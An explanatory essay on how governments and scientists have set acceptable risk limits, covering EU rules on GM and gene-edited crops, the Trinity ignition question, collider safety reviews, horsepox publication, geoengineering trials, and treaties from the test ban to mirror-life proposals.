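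European law has singled out genetic modification since 1990. A company must obtain approval for each genetically modified (GM) organism, however small the change. The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, is now grown commercially there, mostly in Spain. Yet European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, so the EU's caution applies much more to growing GM crops than to using them.

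Disagreement about the facts explains little of this contrast. In 2010 the European Commission summed up 25 years of research it had funded and concluded that GM plants were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2016 the US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about the GM foods then on the market.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 over its halt in approving genetically modified (GM) products. In 2006, a WTO panel found that the halt had caused undue delay, which broke the trade rules on food safety and plant health. It also found that six member states had banned particular GM products without an adequate risk assessment, although the EU's own scientific committees had assessed those products. The panel ruled on procedure. A country may choose a strict level of protection, but it has to act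 on a risk assessment and reach a decision in reasonable time. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the precautionary principle was part of international law.

Even so, the ruling did little to bring GM crops into European fields. Governments had struggled to defend their bans as safety measures, but in 2015 the EU let member states refuse cultivation on policy grounds, such as land use or agriculture, without having to claim that a crop was dangerous. Of the 28 member states, 17 did so for all or most of their territory.

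The EU's position began to change with gene editing, which can make small alterations without adding DNA from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation that relaxes those rules for many plants made with "new genomic techniques". Because Parliament made no amendments, the Council of the EU (2026) lists the regulation as adopted, though it still has to be signed and published.

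The regulation divides these plants into two categories. The first covers plants whose genetic changes could also arise in nature or through conventional breeding. The law will treat them much like conventional crops, according to Lithuania's Ministry of Environment in *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026). Plants in the second category remain under stricter rules. According to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, member states may restrict or ban their cultivation, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category. The law takes effect 20 days after publication. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that it will apply two years later, so it will not apply before 2028.

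Supporters of the law quoted by Agriland expect crops that cope better with the climate and need fewer pesticides. Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of GM crops, says the law in effect deregulates the vast majority of new GM plants. Both may be right, since the dispute is partly about whether a change that could have happened naturally needs any special control. In the United States, by contrast, a federal court in December 2024 struck down a 2020 rule that had exempted many such plants from review.

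### Why the limits differ

Two comparisons between a few rich countries can rule out some simple explanations, but they cannot isolate a single cause because the countries differ in too many ways.

Accidents affect policy mostly in countries that are already divided over a technology. Germany closed reactors in response to the Fukushima accident, while France did not, though people in both countries had seen the same pictures. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that had already governed, and one of its largest states voted two weeks after the accident. An accident can greatly affect when a decision is made without being the main reason for it.

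Economic interests explain the differences between countries on nuclear power fairly well. France had no coal industry able to replace its reactors, and a state-owned company ran them. Economic interests explain less about GM crops, since Europe had large biotechnology companies of its own in the 1990s and they failed to prevent the halt in approvals.

Trust in regulators may explain part of that failure. In March 1996 the British government, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness. American GM soya reached European ports that autumn. George Gaskell and colleagues reported in 1999 that Americans trusted food biotechnology regulators more than Europeans did. But their surveys could not show whether distrust caused opposition to GM food or whether people who disliked it came to distrust the officials who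 approved it.

Legal tradition changes too slowly to explain sudden reversals such as Germany's, but it can keep a limit in place after opinion or evidence has changed. European law defined GM organisms by the technique used to make them, so in 2018 the court applied that definition to gene editing. Changing that outcome took another eight years.

A government's risk limit may also depend on which scientific experts it happens to consult, because experts disagree. Clahsen and colleagues distinguish between experts who interpret the evidence differently and experts who agree on the evidence but differ about what risk is acceptable. Experts interpreted the evidence differently for the weedkiller glyphosate, which the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while the EU's food safety authority judged it unlikely to cause cancer. On complex issues,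 advisers also disagree about whether they should recommend a policy at all.

All of these explanations can hold even if countries care equally about preventing deaths. A country may regulate one danger more strictly than another because doing so costs less. Britain banned the manufacture of the cancer-causing chemical 2-naphthylamine in 1967, and HSE still supported the ban in 2001, partly because industry had alternatives. If people had needed the chemical and there had been no substitute, Britain might have tolerated the same danger under strict controls.

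The absence of a rule is even harder to interpret. British companies could take teenagers canoeing or climbing without a licence until 1996. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government consulted the public about a licensing system of a kind it normally reserved for explosives factories and nuclear plants. The public supported it, although the consultation paper noted that deaths had been rare. People may have accepted the danger before the accident and changed their minds, or they may never have thought about it until then.

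## Cases in which a few people took a risk for everyone

Governments usually set limits on a technology after it has hurt someone. On a few occasions, scientists or entrepreneurs faced a possible danger to the whole world before any regulator had a rule for it. They had to judge the danger themselves, and they differed greatly in how carefully they did it and whom they consulted.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

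In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The heat from fusion would cause more fusion, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely, and the others soon agreed. Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

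Emil Konopinski later studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. The best-known version of the calculation, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first explosion. It compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen heats the air with the rate at which electrons in the hot air lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is so transparent. The reaction can spread only if the heating exceeds the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that every close collision would cause fusion. Even then, the loss exceeded the heating at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where the loss was about 1.6 times the heating. By their figures, a bomb would have to burn more than a million kilograms of fissile material to heat enough air to that temperature, while the first bomb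 contained about six kilograms.

The three physicists still left open a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work. They wrote this caveat after the first test, so it is weak evidence of what they believed in July 1945, although Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, cites it as a sign that they hesitated before the test.

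Compton's limit is the only one anyone is known to have applied, and its origin is disputed. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a magazine article in 1959. Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, but that the calculated chance was slightly lower. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, presents the figure as a condition Compton set beforehand. Others treat it as the calculated risk, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

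The 1946 report contains no probability, and Kent argues that nobody could derive one from it. Bethe gave two different explanations for Compton's figure. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he suggested, through a colleague, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and he called it far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he never corrected Buck's article in the three years between its publication and his death.

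If Compton's limit was really a three-in-a-million chance of ending mankind, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. Yet in the same interview, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. He seems to have thought some chances of ending mankind were small enough to ignore.

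The decision stayed within the bomb project, and no known record shows that anyone consulted the president about it. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, so the fear of a German bomb no longer justified the risk. But President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) explains that postponing the test would have left him negotiating without knowing whether the United States had a working bomb. Hours before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves.

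The public heard about the danger only after the test. *Time* reported Bethe's assurance to a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) addressed the same worry in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In March 1946, with an underwater test approaching, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if scientists seemed careless. The underwater test went ahead in July.

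The physicists were right, and governments have since set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that even a 20-million-megaton bomb could not ignite the oceans unless they contained 20 times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as they do.

But experts in the same field made a serious mistake in 1954. The Los Alamos designers of the Castle Bravo test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test to show that an argument can fail even when the people making it know the theory and have every reason to be careful.

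### Using the Moon to test a collider's safety

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might destroy the Earth, so the laboratory asked four physicists to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possible disasters. The collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. They might show that empty space is unstable by triggering its change into a different form, which would spread at the speed of light. Or they might produce a negatively charged "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert the nuclei around it into more of itself.

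The review relied mainly on theory. A dangerous strangelet would have to meet several conditions, each of which the physicists considered unlikely. But they also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. Let q be the chance that one collision causes a disaster, and suppose that nature has carried out N comparable collisions without one. Then q × N is probably not much more than 1. A collider that makes n collisions therefore has a total risk p of at most about

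p = n × q ≤ n/N.

Brookhaven planned about 2 × 10^11 collisions over ten years. About 10^47 comparable ones have occurred in the region of space whose effects could have reached the Earth by now. For the instability of empty space, the limit is therefore

2 × 10^11 / 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36.

A strangelet would destroy only what was near it, so the physicists needed a particular object that had survived similar collisions. They chose the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Cosmic rays have caused about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on its surface. Dividing the number of collisions planned at Brookhaven by that number would give a risk of 2 × 10^−17. But Brookhaven was going to collide gold nuclei at higher energies, and gold is about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Depending on which lunar collisions they counted as equivalent, the physicists got upper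 limits on the risk from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000.

The comparison with the Moon has another weakness. When a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, the debris keeps moving fast, so it is less likely to react with the matter around it. Debris from a head-on collision in a collider can be nearly at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore studied collisions between cosmic rays in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would eventually drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Because exploding stars are rare, the three calculated a risk of at most 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten years. But this argument fails if strangelets last long enough to do damage in a laboratory and then decay before they reach a star.

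Kent points out that the Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the true risk were equal to the calculated limit, the expected number of disasters on the Moon over its lifetime would be one, and the chance of none would be e^−1, or 37%. So the Moon could easily have survived even if the collider had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth. To be 95% confident, the physicists would have had to set the limit three times as high.

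### How much risk should a collider be allowed?

Nobody had decided beforehand what chance of destroying the Earth would be acceptable. In the first version of the Brookhaven review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that limits on the risk as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed that phrase after Kent objected, and explicitly declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

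Kent multiplied the calculated upper limits on the risk by the world's population, then 6 billion. A risk of 2 in 100 million gives 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 gives 60,000. He doubted that the government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula, who led CERN's panel on the question, called this multiplication "absurd". The method is standard in risk analysis, but Kent's figures are upper limits on the expected deaths, and he accepted that the true risk might be zero.

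Kent also compared several possible rules for setting a limit:

| Rule | Highest acceptable yearly risk of destroying humanity |
|---|---|
| No more than the risk from a large asteroid | About 1 in 10^9 |
| As strict as British rules on radioactive waste | 1 in 10^15 |
| The same, counting people over the next billion years | 1 in 10^22 |

Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed the asteroid rule. Kent rejects it because an unavoidable natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. The British rules allowed roughly a one in a million chance per year of an accident that would kill about five people. An accident that killed 6 billion would be about a billion times worse, so Kent made his limit a billion times stricter. The Moon's survival cannot show that a collider meets that limit, so anyone who accepts it must rely on the theoretical arguments, which Kent did not try to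 assess.

The laboratory chose the reviewers, who were all physicists. Kent understood that the government had authorised the collider based partly on the review's first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the revision. The collider started in 2000. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

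In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the Brookhaven argument. Anyone who can examine the evidence must live on a planet that has survived, even if most planets have been destroyed. The Earth's survival is therefore poor evidence of safety. They corrected for this with estimates of when planets formed and concluded that the risk was below 1 in 10^12 a year.

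For Ord and colleagues, this is an example of a general problem. A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of error adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the report's estimate.

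An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Physicists may be more careful, but the calculation based on exploding stars has about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole calculation would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

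They applied this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN, the European physics laboratory, was about to start near Geneva. People feared that it would create black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each intended to hold if the ones before it failed:

- Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have produced black holes that stopped inside the Earth, without harming it.
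- If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or quickly destroy dense stars, such as white dwarfs and neutron stars. Astronomers can see that such stars live for a very long time.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. That figure may be correct if the physics is correct, but the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument is vastly larger than 10^−40.

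Ord and colleagues calculated how safe the collider would have to be for someone willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of catastrophe would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality were flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low and called for further review by experts both inside and outside physics.

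But a flaw in a safety argument does not create a danger. Jaffe and colleagues had made a similar point about Brookhaven, that assumptions which invalidate the evidence from the Moon do not make a strangelet more likely. A physicist who puts the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong at one in a billion, rather than 0.15%, would expect less than a thousandth of a death. The formula makes clear that the two sides disagree about this probability, but it cannot determine the right value. Independent arguments help more, and Ord and colleagues credit CERN with providing them. Three independent arguments that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing would all fail only once in a billion cases, though arguments that share some physics are more likely to fail together.

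Opponents also went to court. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that CERN has legal immunity in its host countries and that an American judge dismissed a lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction. No court ruled on whether the collider was safe. A judge who reached that question would have needed expert witnesses, and most people who understood the physics had careers that depended on it. CERN answers to a council in which each member state has one vote, and there were then 20 member states. Other countries had no vote, though their citizens would also have died if the danger had been real. The collider began colliding protons in 2009 without causing harm, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012.

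### Publishing the synthesis of horsepox

In 2016 a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta synthesized horsepox virus. The American drug company Tonix paid for the work because it wanted to develop a smallpox vaccine. Critics mainly feared that a detailed account of the work would help someone bring back smallpox, a related virus that killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it.

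Nobody produced a credible estimate of this danger. Physicists can calculate whether nitrogen will burn, but the harm from a scientific paper depends on the skill and intentions of unknown readers. There was also no numerical limit on how much risk to accept. The journal *PLOS ONE* sent the paper to a committee that reviews research that could be misused. The committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published the paper in January 2018. Two other journals had turned it down. An author can keep submitting a paper until one journal accepts it, so the most permissive editors can decide for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

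Evans told an advisory committee of the World Health Organization about the work in late 2016, after his team had finished it, and reporters made it public in 2017. By the time the journal had to decide whether to publish the details, the world already knew that the synthesis was possible. Supporters thought the paper would help vaccine developers and force governments to face an existing threat. Critics replied that smallpox vaccines were already available and that governments could have been warned without publishing the methods.

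No attack is known to have followed publication, but a few years without one is weak evidence that publishing was safe. The risk from a test explosion is over in seconds, while a paper remains available to anyone who may want to misuse it later. In 2024, biologists warned against creating mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) before anyone could make it.

### Cooling the Earth without asking

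Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth, usually by spraying particles into the stratosphere. It could lower temperatures quickly, but it could also change rainfall, and it would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. Baum worries most that the spraying could stop suddenly. The particles fall out within years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic ended the spraying, decades of suppressed warming could return quickly, while people were already struggling with the first disaster. Not using the technology is also risky, because extreme warming could make parts of the world too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors.

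Researchers at Harvard wanted to study how sunlight-reflecting particles behave by releasing at most a couple of kilograms from a balloon, too little to have a noticeable effect on the climate. The university appointed an independent committee to advise on whether to proceed. In 2021 the team planned a flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the research could lead to a technology with catastrophic risks. The committee recommended a delay, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without flying the balloon.

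In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched two balloons from Mexico's Baja California, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. He did not ask anyone's permission and could not confirm that the balloons had reached the stratosphere. The company sold "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments, and complained that the company had acted without notice or consent. The company continued in the United States, where in April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its launches.

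The Harvard team was willing to consult others, which gave opponents a chance to stop its experiment. The start-up told nobody before its launches, so it faced no opposition until afterward. Neither released enough material to endanger anyone. But if consultation mainly stops researchers who are willing to consult, the least careful people may end up running the experiments.

Much larger sums arrived in 2025. Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million from private investors that October. It said it would deploy the particles only for governments, which leaves the decision to public authorities. But its investors will profit only if a government goes ahead, so the company has a reason to understate the danger. Britain's research agency ARIA also committed about £57 million of public money that year to a programme that included small outdoor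 experiments.

Governments have not agreed on a common limit for geoengineering. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention adopted a non-binding decision against large-scale geoengineering that exempted small scientific studies. In 2024 countries at the UN Environment Assembly could not agree even to set up a group of experts on solar geoengineering. Florida banned the practice in 2025, but neither Florida nor Mexico can stop particles released elsewhere from drifting overhead.

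### What the cases can show

Nobody in these cases, except possibly Compton, set an acceptable probability in advance and then compared the danger with it. The people who assessed the danger usually belonged to the project or were chosen by someone who did. Kent recommends agreeing on a limit first, then having experts with no stake in the experiment study the danger well before it begins. This would have been practical for the colliders, which took years to build, but much harder in 1945, when the project was secret and the country was at war.

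The number of people who could take the risk also varied widely. Only the United States could test an atomic bomb in 1945, so a decision in Washington could have prevented the test. Many laboratories can synthesize a virus, and anyone can launch a balloon, so persuading one team to stop does not remove the danger.

Physicists could reduce their uncertainty by calculating and observing. Better measurements would help less with horsepox or geoengineering, because those dangers depend partly on what other people do over the coming decades.

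Famous cases are a biased sample. Historians know about the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere because physicists discussed it and left records. A danger that nobody noticed would leave no such record, nor would a project that a worried researcher quietly abandoned, so the famous cases cannot show how often a few people risk everyone's lives.

Physics gives us reason to think that the Trinity test carried a negligible risk. Surviving a gamble does not show that it was safe, because people can also survive a dangerous one.

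In 1974 astronomers at Arecibo, in Puerto Rico, sent a radio message towards stars 25,000 light years away. Baum counts this as a risk taken for all humanity, since nobody knows how another civilisation would respond. A reply could not arrive for about 50,000 years, so the outcome is still unknown.

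## Cases in which countries agreed on a limit

Treaties have sometimes limited dangers that no country could keep out on its own. Countries have ended nuclear tests in the open air, nearly eliminated the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and brought almost every airline under common safety rules. They have made only partial progress on climate change and mirror life. In most of these cases, nobody first settled how much risk was acceptable.

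### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In 1959 scientists found radioactive fallout in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and public opposition to nuclear testing grew. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were already discussing a ban on all tests, and they carried out no full-scale tests for nearly three years. But the Arms Control Association recounts that the talks stalled over verification. The Americans wanted inspections, while the Soviets wanted to sign a treaty first and work out how to check it later. According to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, the Soviets argued that instruments outside a country's borders would be enough.

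Whether a country could detect a nuclear test abroad with its own equipment depended on where the bomb went off. An explosion in the air throws up debris that the wind carries across borders, and an American aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb that way in 1949. A small underground explosion, however, can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. The negotiators set this dispute aside that summer, and the treaty of August 1963 bans tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that underground tests are allowed unless they send radioactive debris across a border. The Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that the American, Soviet and British governments never agreed on a verification system, yet signed less than a month after meeting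 in Moscow. Each relied on its own aircraft, instruments and satellites to detect violations.

The treaty sets no acceptable dose of radiation or probability of harm. The UN's scientific committee on radiation later estimated that fallout gave the average person 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, about a twentieth of the natural dose. Regulators usually assume that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by about 5% per sievert (1,000 millisieverts). On that assumption, the year's fallout gave each person about a 1 in 180,000 chance of dying from cancer. Under the later British framework, a yearly risk of that size would count as tolerable. But across the world's 3.2 billion people, it comes to about 18,000 deaths. Most of the population lived in countries that had no bomb and had never agreed to the tests.

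France and China stayed outside the treaty without penalty and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Members did not always comply either. Their underground tests sometimes vented radioactive gas that crossed borders, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two superpowers avoided publicly criticizing each other over possible breaches.

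The UN committee estimates that the average yearly dose from fallout has since dropped to about a twentieth of its 1963 level. The arms race continued, with well over a thousand further tests underground. The governments gave up little by agreeing to stop polluting the air, because they could go on developing weapons.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, at talks held under the UN Environment Programme, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

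The Montreal Protocol's 50% cut in CFCs was a compromise between American negotiators, who had first asked for about 95%, and the European Community, which had preferred something close to a freeze. Nobody derived the figure from an acceptable number of cancers, and scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The treaty made up for this by being easy to tighten. After scientists confirmed the link, governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. An early OECD review lists this progressive tightening among the treaty's main innovations, along with its funding, compliance procedure and trade restrictions.

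The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions took away most of the advantage of staying out. UNEP's *Article 4* required every member to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in January 1990. Later provisions extended the ban to exports and to goods such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it was meeting the treaty's limits. Each new member shrank the market open to the remaining non-members, so staying out meant losing more trade. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and a fund that has since provided more than $4 billion helped them pay for the change. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

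The United States, the largest user of CFCs, had a strong reason to cut them even if other countries did not, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over the following century and more. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. Estimates over such a long period are rough, but this one would have to be more than 60 times too high for the benefits to fall below the cost.

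Governments report their own production and trade, and a committee of ten countries follows up on problems. Scientists can also check the reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and within a few years the extra emissions had largely stopped.

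According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer is recovering and should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Industry replaced many CFCs with chemicals that don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut those as well.

### Safety standards for international flights

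Fifty-two countries signed the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in 1944, and 193 now belong to the body it created, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO sets minimum standards in areas such as pilots' licences, aircraft and air traffic control. If a country certifies its aircraft and crews to at least those standards, other members must recognise the certificates. A country can opt out of a standard by notifying ICAO, but the others may then refuse its certificates.

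Engineers in this field did adopt numerical limits, though not in the treaty itself. American and European rules require that any failure that would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which in practice means less than a 1 in a billion chance per hour of flight. Regulators worked this out from past accidents. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one in 10 million hours. Assuming that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, they divided by 100:

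1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The starting point was the safety record that passengers already tolerated, the same kind of evidence Chauncey Starr had used to try to infer acceptable risk. ICAO uses a similar target of no more than 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of vertical separation in airspace where the vertical distance between aircraft has been reduced.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited its members' safety authorities since 1999, but most of the pressure to meet its standards comes from other governments. Since 1992 the United States has assessed whether foreign authorities meet those standards, and airlines from countries that fail cannot open new routes to the United States. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. Thailand failed both an ICAO audit and the US assessment in 2015. Several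 Asian countries stopped Thai airlines from adding routes, and the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that an airline passenger's chance of being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 per flight in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, radar and training would have produced some of this improvement without a treaty. Agreement was also easier on aviation safety than in most fields, because when a country neglects it, the country's own passengers are the first to die and its airlines lose foreign customers.

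Mutual recognition can also spread a mistake. Regulators around the world had accepted the American certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model within a day of the second crash, and the United States was among the last to do so. Investigators found the fault and Boeing corrected it.

### The 2°C goal

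The economist William Nordhaus suggested in 1975 that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. He called his method of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory". In 1990 a group convened by the Stockholm Environment Institute proposed two limits, 1°C for safety and 2°C as an upper bound beyond which it expected the risk of serious damage to rise rapidly. Germany's climate advisers reached 2°C by a different method in 1995. They took the highest global temperature of recent geological history and added half a degree of tolerance. The result was about 2°C above the pre-industrial level.

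None of these arguments establishes a point at which the climate becomes dangerous. But 2°C was a round, plausible number that governments could agree on. The European Union adopted it as a limit in 1996, and the UN climate talks followed in 2010. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, a figure that low-lying island states had pressed for.

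The agreement does not say how certain the world should be of meeting either goal. Scientists cannot calculate how much carbon dioxide people may still emit without choosing a probability, because they do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, gave these budgets in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020:

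| Chance of staying below the limit | Budget for 1.5°C | Budget for 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1,350 |
| 67% | 400 | 1,150 |
| 83% | 300 | 900 |

The world emits a little over 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Raising the chance of staying below 2°C from 50% to 83% would shrink the remaining carbon budget by about 11 years of emissions at that rate. Analysts most often quote the budgets for a 50% or 67% chance, which leave a one in two or one in three chance of exceeding the limit. Governments that endorse the same temperature limit can therefore differ by more than a decade on when emissions must stop, and no treaty requires them to state which probability they are using.

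The World Meteorological Organization estimates that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, and 2025 about 1.44°C warmer. The Paris goal concerns the average over decades, so a single year above 1.5°C does not breach it, but that average was already around 1.4°C. UNEP calculated in November 2025 that warming this century would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges and 2.8°C under existing policies. There is about a one in three chance that warming will exceed these figures.

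Each country chooses its own pledge under the Paris Agreement and reports on its progress, and the committee that reviews compliance cannot punish anyone. The United States left for the second time in January 2026 without any penalty under the treaty. That month, the European Union began charging for the carbon in certain imports, which puts some pressure on countries from outside the treaty. Expected warming has fallen somewhat since countries adopted the agreement, when UNEP projected 3 to 3.5°C. Much of the improvement probably comes from lower prices for solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which government policies inspired by the agreement's goal helped to bring about.

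### Mirror life

The proposed limit on mirror life is much simpler, since people would have to refrain from building something that does not yet exist. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that mirror bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. The 38 signatories worked in nine countries and included people who had once hoped to build mirror bacteria.

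"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", a 2024 paper in Science, recommended against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The paper gave no probability of catastrophe, but it could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Its conclusion did not depend on a probability because it saw little benefit in creating the organisms. Chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without them, so few medicines would be lost. The paper also did not trust containment, since laboratories have accidents and someone else could copy the organism without its safeguards.

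International bodies have mostly endorsed this view. In February 2026, the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* found few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. A month later, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to define red lines. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (October 2026), UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium, and further talks took place in Singapore that September. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations for governments. Its four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen.

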